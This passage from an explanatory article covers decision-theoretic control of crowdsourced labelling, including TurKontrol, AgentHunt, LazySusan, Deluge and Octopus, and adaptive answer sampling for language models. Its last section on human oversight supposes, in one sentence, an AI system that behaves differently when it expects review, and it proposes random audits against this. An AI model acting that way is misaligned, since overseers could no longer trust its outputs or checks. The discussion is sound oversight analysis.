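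The group tested this on named-entity recognition, which means labelling what a name in a text refers to. In one workflow, TagFlow, workers choose the right set of category tags from Freebase, a database of facts. In the other, WikiFlow, they choose the matching Wikipedia article, and the workflow then looks up the article's tags. In a sentence about the states of Vermont and Washington, the tag sets for "Washington" are easy to confuse, while the opening lines of the articles clearly distinguish the state from the capital.

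For training, workers did each of 50 tasks 40 times in each workflow, for a total of 4,000 jobs costing $60 with Amazon's commission. The program learned from these by expectation–maximisation, without expert answers. The average error parameter was slightly lower for TagFlow (0.538) than for WikiFlow (0.547), so AgentHunt always started with TagFlow, and the group had TurKontrol, here in its version for simple two-way questions, use TagFlow throughout. Two nearly equal workflows are a favourable case for AgentHunt because, as Dai and colleagues note, it would switch less readily if the alternative were much harder on average.

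In simulation, each job cost 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 10 to 10,000. TurKontrol and AgentHunt did about equally well at the lowest penalty, but AgentHunt did better as the penalty rose. Most of the difference came from questions that were hard in TagFlow and easy in WikiFlow. TurKontrol bought a huge number of votes on these questions, while AgentHunt soon switched to WikiFlow. On questions that were easy in TagFlow, AgentHunt spent slightly more because it used WikiFlow to double-check. As in the earlier simulations, the questions came from the controllers' own starting beliefs, so real tasks were a harder test.

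The live test used 106 new tasks and a penalty of 100. TurKontrol spent less than AgentHunt, so the group also ran TurKontrol with a penalty of 300, which raised its spending to about the same level as AgentHunt's. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Controller | Errors | Accuracy | Average cost | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurKontrol | 15 | 85.85% | 4.21 | −18.35 |
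| TurKontrol, penalty 300 | 16 | 84.91% | 6.26 | −21.35 |
| AgentHunt | 8 | 92.45% | 5.81 | −13.36 |
| AgentHunt without a training phase | 7 | 93.40% | 7.25 | −13.85 |

AgentHunt made half as many errors as the version of TurKontrol that spent about as much. That version bought almost 50% more votes than the cheaper version but made one more mistake, which Dai and colleagues put down to chance. One would also expect this result if the remaining errors were on questions that TagFlow makes hard or misleading, where more TagFlow votes do little good.

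AgentHunt's whole advantage over TurKontrol was eight fewer errors, and a single expert supplied the right answers, so a few debatable labels could change the result noticeably. The published test gives p < 0.01 for the difference in net utility, but comparing 8 errors with 16 as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers may have compared the controllers task by task, which would be reasonable because both worked on the same 106 tasks. Such a test can reach p < 0.01 if AgentHunt's errors were mostly on tasks that TurKontrol also got wrong.

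In the live test, AgentHunt cost 7% less than the TurKontrol with the higher penalty but 38% more than the ordinary one. The short 2012 account of AgentHunt omits the ordinary TurKontrol's result. In the abstract of a 2017 doctoral thesis, *The Intelligent Management of Crowd-Powered Machine Learning*, Lin wrote that AgentHunt and a later controller produce better labels at a lower cost than the best existing methods.

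The version without a training phase starts with no information about which workflow is harder and assumes γ = 1 for every worker. As it finishes tasks, it re-estimates the parameters and plans again. One time in ten it takes an action that looks second-best to learn more, though it never submits an answer it estimates to be wrong. Its net utility did not differ significantly from the trained version's (p = 0.4), although a test with 106 tasks could easily have missed a moderate difference. It clearly needed less training. Learning during the test took about 150 extra votes in total, compared with the 4,000 jobs that the trained version needed before it could start.

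## How the work was received, and its bearing on data quality and human oversight

The researchers expected such savings to matter well beyond picture descriptions. The abstract of their National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on Grantome, said that progress could affect hundreds of thousands of people and help a fast-growing industry. The documented uptake is more modest, and much of the evidence for it comes from their own later papers.

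### The patent, Clowder and later citations

Dai and colleagues filed a patent application in March 2011 and assigned it to the University of Washington. Its broad claims cover computer-run workflows in which a program uses a utility function to make a choice before and after every task, and updates an estimate of each worker's ability. One claim covers changing the price of a task partway through, which TurKontrol could not do. The patent database Patsnap lists the application as inactive and counts 50 later documents that cite it. Patent citations usually point to earlier work on similar ideas, so they are weak evidence that anybody used the method.

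Weld and colleagues also planned a more general successor called Clowder, which they were "just starting to implement" in 2011. It would choose among a library of workflow patterns, set prices and bonuses, test page layouts, and apply what it learned about one kind of job to similar ones. Mausam (2012) was still presenting the design in course slides that November. Parts of the plan later appeared as separate research systems. The papers on them report simulations and experiments, but don't establish whether any business ever ran TurKontrol or Clowder in production.

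*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 68 papers on crowdsourcing workflows, gives a rough idea of how far decision-theoretic control spread among workflow designers. It cites only four works for using decision theory to choose the number of responses, and one for using expected utility to choose between workflows. It credits POMDPs with "great efficiencies" in crowdsourcing, but Weld co-wrote the review, so this praise is not independent. The review also excluded systems that only collect votes, so it misses some of the work closest to TurKontrol's yes/no version.

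### Limits the group went on to address

TurKontrol's voting model works only if every possible answer is known in advance, which rules out requests such as "find the mobile number of this company's chief executive". *Crowdsourcing Control* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2012) presents LazySusan, a controller for such questions. It tracks the probability that each answer workers have given is correct, and the probability that nobody has given the correct one yet.

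LazySusan also allows for popular mistakes. Several workers might copy the company's main number from the same search result, for example. In this model a worker is right with probability a = (1 − d)^γ, which can fall to 0, whereas TurKontrol's formula stops at one half. If N workers have already given wrong answers, the next worker to make a mistake gives a new wrong answer with probability

θ/(N + θ)

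and otherwise repeats an earlier one, with the more common mistakes more likely. A low θ therefore means that workers tend to make the same mistake.

If a is 0.3, θ is 1, and one worker has already given a wrong answer, the next worker repeats that answer with probability 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 and gives the right answer with probability 0.3. Unlike TurKontrol, LazySusan can represent this situation, but the answers alone may not show which popular answer is wrong. In a live test on math questions from the SAT, a US college admissions exam, LazySusan eliminated 83.2% of majority voting's errors.

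The group then turned to a more labour-intensive workflow. Cascade, an earlier system for creating taxonomies, has workers suggest categories for a collection of items and then decide which categories fit each item. It needs about six times as much labour as an expert. *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2013) described Deluge, which produces taxonomies of comparable quality and uses less than 10% of Cascade's labour on the second step, the most labour-intensive one.

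Some of Deluge's savings don't require probabilities. If a category needs four votes out of five, two votes against it decide the outcome, and paying for more would waste money. TurKit's rule about the third ballot follows the same logic. Deluge also learns which categories tend to go together. Once a worker has said that an item is a person, "actor" becomes more likely and "location" less likely, and the program then asks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty.

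Bragg and colleagues prove that their method for choosing a batch of questions gains at least about 63% as much information as the best possible batch. The proof assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true labels, an assumption the group had avoided in TurKontrol.

TurKontrol also took prices as given and ignored deadlines. *Octopus* (Goel, Rajpal and Mausam, 2017) addressed both for batches of yes/no questions. Higher pay attracts workers and shortens the wait, but leaves less money for further votes. Octopus runs the 2013 POMDP on each question and sends each arriving worker to the question where one more vote should help most. It also adjusts the pay at regular intervals. Planning over its beliefs about every question would take too much computation, so it sets pay using four numbers: the average confidence in the answers, the expected number of votes still needed, the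 time and the current pay.

On real data, Octopus earned up to 37% more reward than the methods it was compared with, though in some settings it only matched them. Goel and colleagues also ran it live on Mechanical Turk and released the code.

None of this helps a requester who cannot set up a POMDP. In an informal test for their 2016 paper, Lin and colleagues introduced scientists unfamiliar with artificial intelligence to POMDPs and asked them to define the states for some simple crowdsourcing problems. None produced a satisfactory answer, and they had particular trouble with the idea of a hidden state.

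The group's remedy was POAPS, a programming language in which experts supply building blocks, such as a voting job and its probability model. A requester combines the blocks in a short program and marks the points where the computer should choose. They could also state a target accuracy and a budget, which is probably easier than putting a dollar value on quality. Lin and colleagues expected non-experts to find the language easy because the sample programs are simple. Their informal test supports only their claim that ordinary POMDPs are too hard for non-experts.

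### Rigid workflows and workers' interests

All these controllers tune a workflow that somebody designed beforehand. Complex work often doesn't fit a predetermined workflow, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that rigid workflows handle unusual cases poorly, especially in subjective tasks. Some crowdsourcing systems therefore let workers or the requester reorganise the work while it is under way. However, workers may write poor instructions for each other, and the errors can spread or send the workflow into an endless loop. AgentHunt and Clowder only partly address the problem of rigidity, because they choose among workflows that a designer has already supplied.

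Another criticism is that such systems neglect the workers. In TurKontrol's utility function, pay appears only as a cost. If the controller gets the same result with 30% less labour, workers earn 30% less from that job, unless requesters use the saving to post more work. This matters to people with little bargaining power. In a survey of 573 Mechanical Turk workers that Weld showed in his 2015 talk, 18% said they sometimes or always relied on the site to make ends meet.

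The controller's records can also harm workers. Weld and colleagues expected requesters to keep detailed knowledge of each worker private, because it would give them an advantage over competitors. But TurKontrol's simple update lowers its rating of a worker who correctly disagrees with the majority, and if the record is private, the worker cannot find out or object. If the requester also rejects the work, the worker may lose access to later jobs.

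Weld and colleagues gave some thought to workers' interests. They suggested spending part of any savings on bonuses for workers who had done well, and they welcomed a proposal to separate payment from evaluation. In Octopus, the requester lists the permitted pay levels and can leave out any below the minimum wage. The requester decides whether to adopt any of these measures, since the mathematics works just as well without them.

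### When agreement is weak evidence

The practical lesson for anyone collecting data is to add checks where the answers are still uncertain. Even TurKit's rule for the third ballot does this, without a POMDP. Such methods depend on disagreement being a good sign of error. If the workers all make the same mistake, an adaptive controller will stop early and assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

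Workers who paste questions into a chatbot are a new source of shared mistakes. Suppose every worker is right 80% of the time. A majority of five independent workers is then right 94% of the time. Now suppose three of the five copy their answers from the same language model, which is also right 80% of the time. Those three always agree, so they decide every vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Each worker's accuracy is unchanged, so knowing every worker's error parameter exactly would not reveal the problem.

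Stopping a vote early can do more harm when workers copy answers from chatbots. If the first two voters copy the same wrong answer, a controller that stops when two people agree will accept it. With a fixed plan of five votes, three independent workers would still have about an even chance of outvoting them. TurKontrol's live experiments took place years before such chatbots existed, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how it would perform with workers who use them.

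Random clicking is easier to handle because the errors are not correlated, and the controller can learn to give a random clicker's votes little weight. But Weld and colleagues warned that spammers could easily inflate the public statistics that made Mechanical Turk workers look reliable. Hidden test questions with known answers help against spam, but they catch a chatbot user only if the chatbot answers incorrectly.

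### Votes from a language model

Researchers have also applied adaptive voting to language models. In a method called self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question a fixed number of times, often 40, and takes the most common answer. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the number of repetitions depend on the answers. Mausam is a co-author, and the paper names the group's crowdsourcing work as an inspiration.

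If the two most common answers have appeared v₁ and v₂ times, their program stops when

P(p > ½) > 0.95, where p follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution.

Here p is the long-run share of samples that give the leading answer, counting only samples that give one of those two answers. Under the rule, sampling stops when the leading answer is ahead four to none, six to one or eight to two.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems.

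| Model | Samples per question: fixed → adaptive | Accuracy: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40 → 10.0 | 76.4% → 76.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40 → 21.7 | 54.0% → 54.1% |
| Code-davinci-002 | 104.1 → 49.4 | 69.7% → 69.8% |

They report that the number of samples fell by a factor of 3.3 on average, and by 3.4 for Code-davinci-002. But going from 104.1 samples to 49.4 is a reduction by a factor of only 2.1. They probably averaged the ratios for the separate problem sets, which gives a set that needs few samples as much weight as a coding set with up to 1,000 samples per problem. Someone paying for all the samples would cut their bill by the smaller factor. The saving is still large, and accuracy hardly changed.

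This is much simpler than TurKontrol, with no prices, worker records or lookahead. It also estimates something different, whether the leading answer would stay in the lead if sampling continued, so a model that usually gives the same wrong answer will pass the test easily. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever ordinary self-consistency fails. The models they tested are now old, but research on adjusting computation adaptively has continued, and *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) cites their method.

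Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explain why lessons from crowds apply only partly to language models. Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, who bring different knowledge. When the researchers asked a model directly for ways to improve short stories, 39 of its 50 suggestions were to add plot events or introduce a character, though they did not test diversity systematically. They also found mixed evidence on whether models can check their own work, with some studies showing models rating their earlier mistakes as correct.

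In some crowdsourcing systems, workers debate a question only when they disagree. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that language models may benefit from debating every question. This would give up the savings from adaptive checking, but it makes sense if agreement between a model's answers is weak evidence that they are right.

The team's language-model version of Cascade made about 18,900 calls per run on average, mostly to compare one item with one category, so making fewer calls would certainly save money. Deluge saved over 90% of the human labour at this step, so its way of choosing questions would be an obvious one to try. However, Deluge assumes that errors are independent, which would be even less realistic with one model answering every question than it is with a crowd. In 2023, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote that POMDPs had "barely been considered" for chains of language-model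 calls.

### Human oversight

In 2010 Dai and colleagues asked whether a program could control crowdsourcing workflows "without human intervention". In TurKontrol, a program supervises the human workers.

The program still depends on human decisions. The requester sets the utility function, experts label the training questions, and in the live experiments the researchers wrote the rules against spam. A mistake in any of these affects every later choice. If the utility function undervalues quality, for example, the controller will stop too early on every picture, and nobody will notice unless they inspect the finished descriptions.

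The same mathematics could also ration human review of AI output. This is an inference from the model, and the TurKontrol papers do not propose it. Suppose an output has probability p of being wrong, a reviewer catches a fraction c of errors, and an uncaught error costs L. A review is worth buying if

p · c · L > price of the review.

If an error costs $100, a reviewer catches 80% of errors and a review costs $2, people should review any output with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

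Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sketched a similar design for customer service, in which a language model produces several answers to a customer's question and the system can pass the customer to a human representative if the answers don't agree well enough. They did not build or test it. They also found that many papers on language-model chains mention human involvement as a possibility, but few put it into practice.

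Rationing review in this way depends on an accurate estimate of p. If a model is consistently wrong about something, its answers will agree, the estimate of p will be small, and no person will check the answers. TurKontrol's assumption that workers do their best and do not collude would also fail for an AI system that behaved differently when it expected a review. One remedy is to review a random sample of the outputs that look safe. The formula above would never select these reviews, because it counts only the benefit to the output under review and not what the check reveals about the others. The untrained version of AgentHunt occasionally took second-best actions for a similar reason, to gain information.
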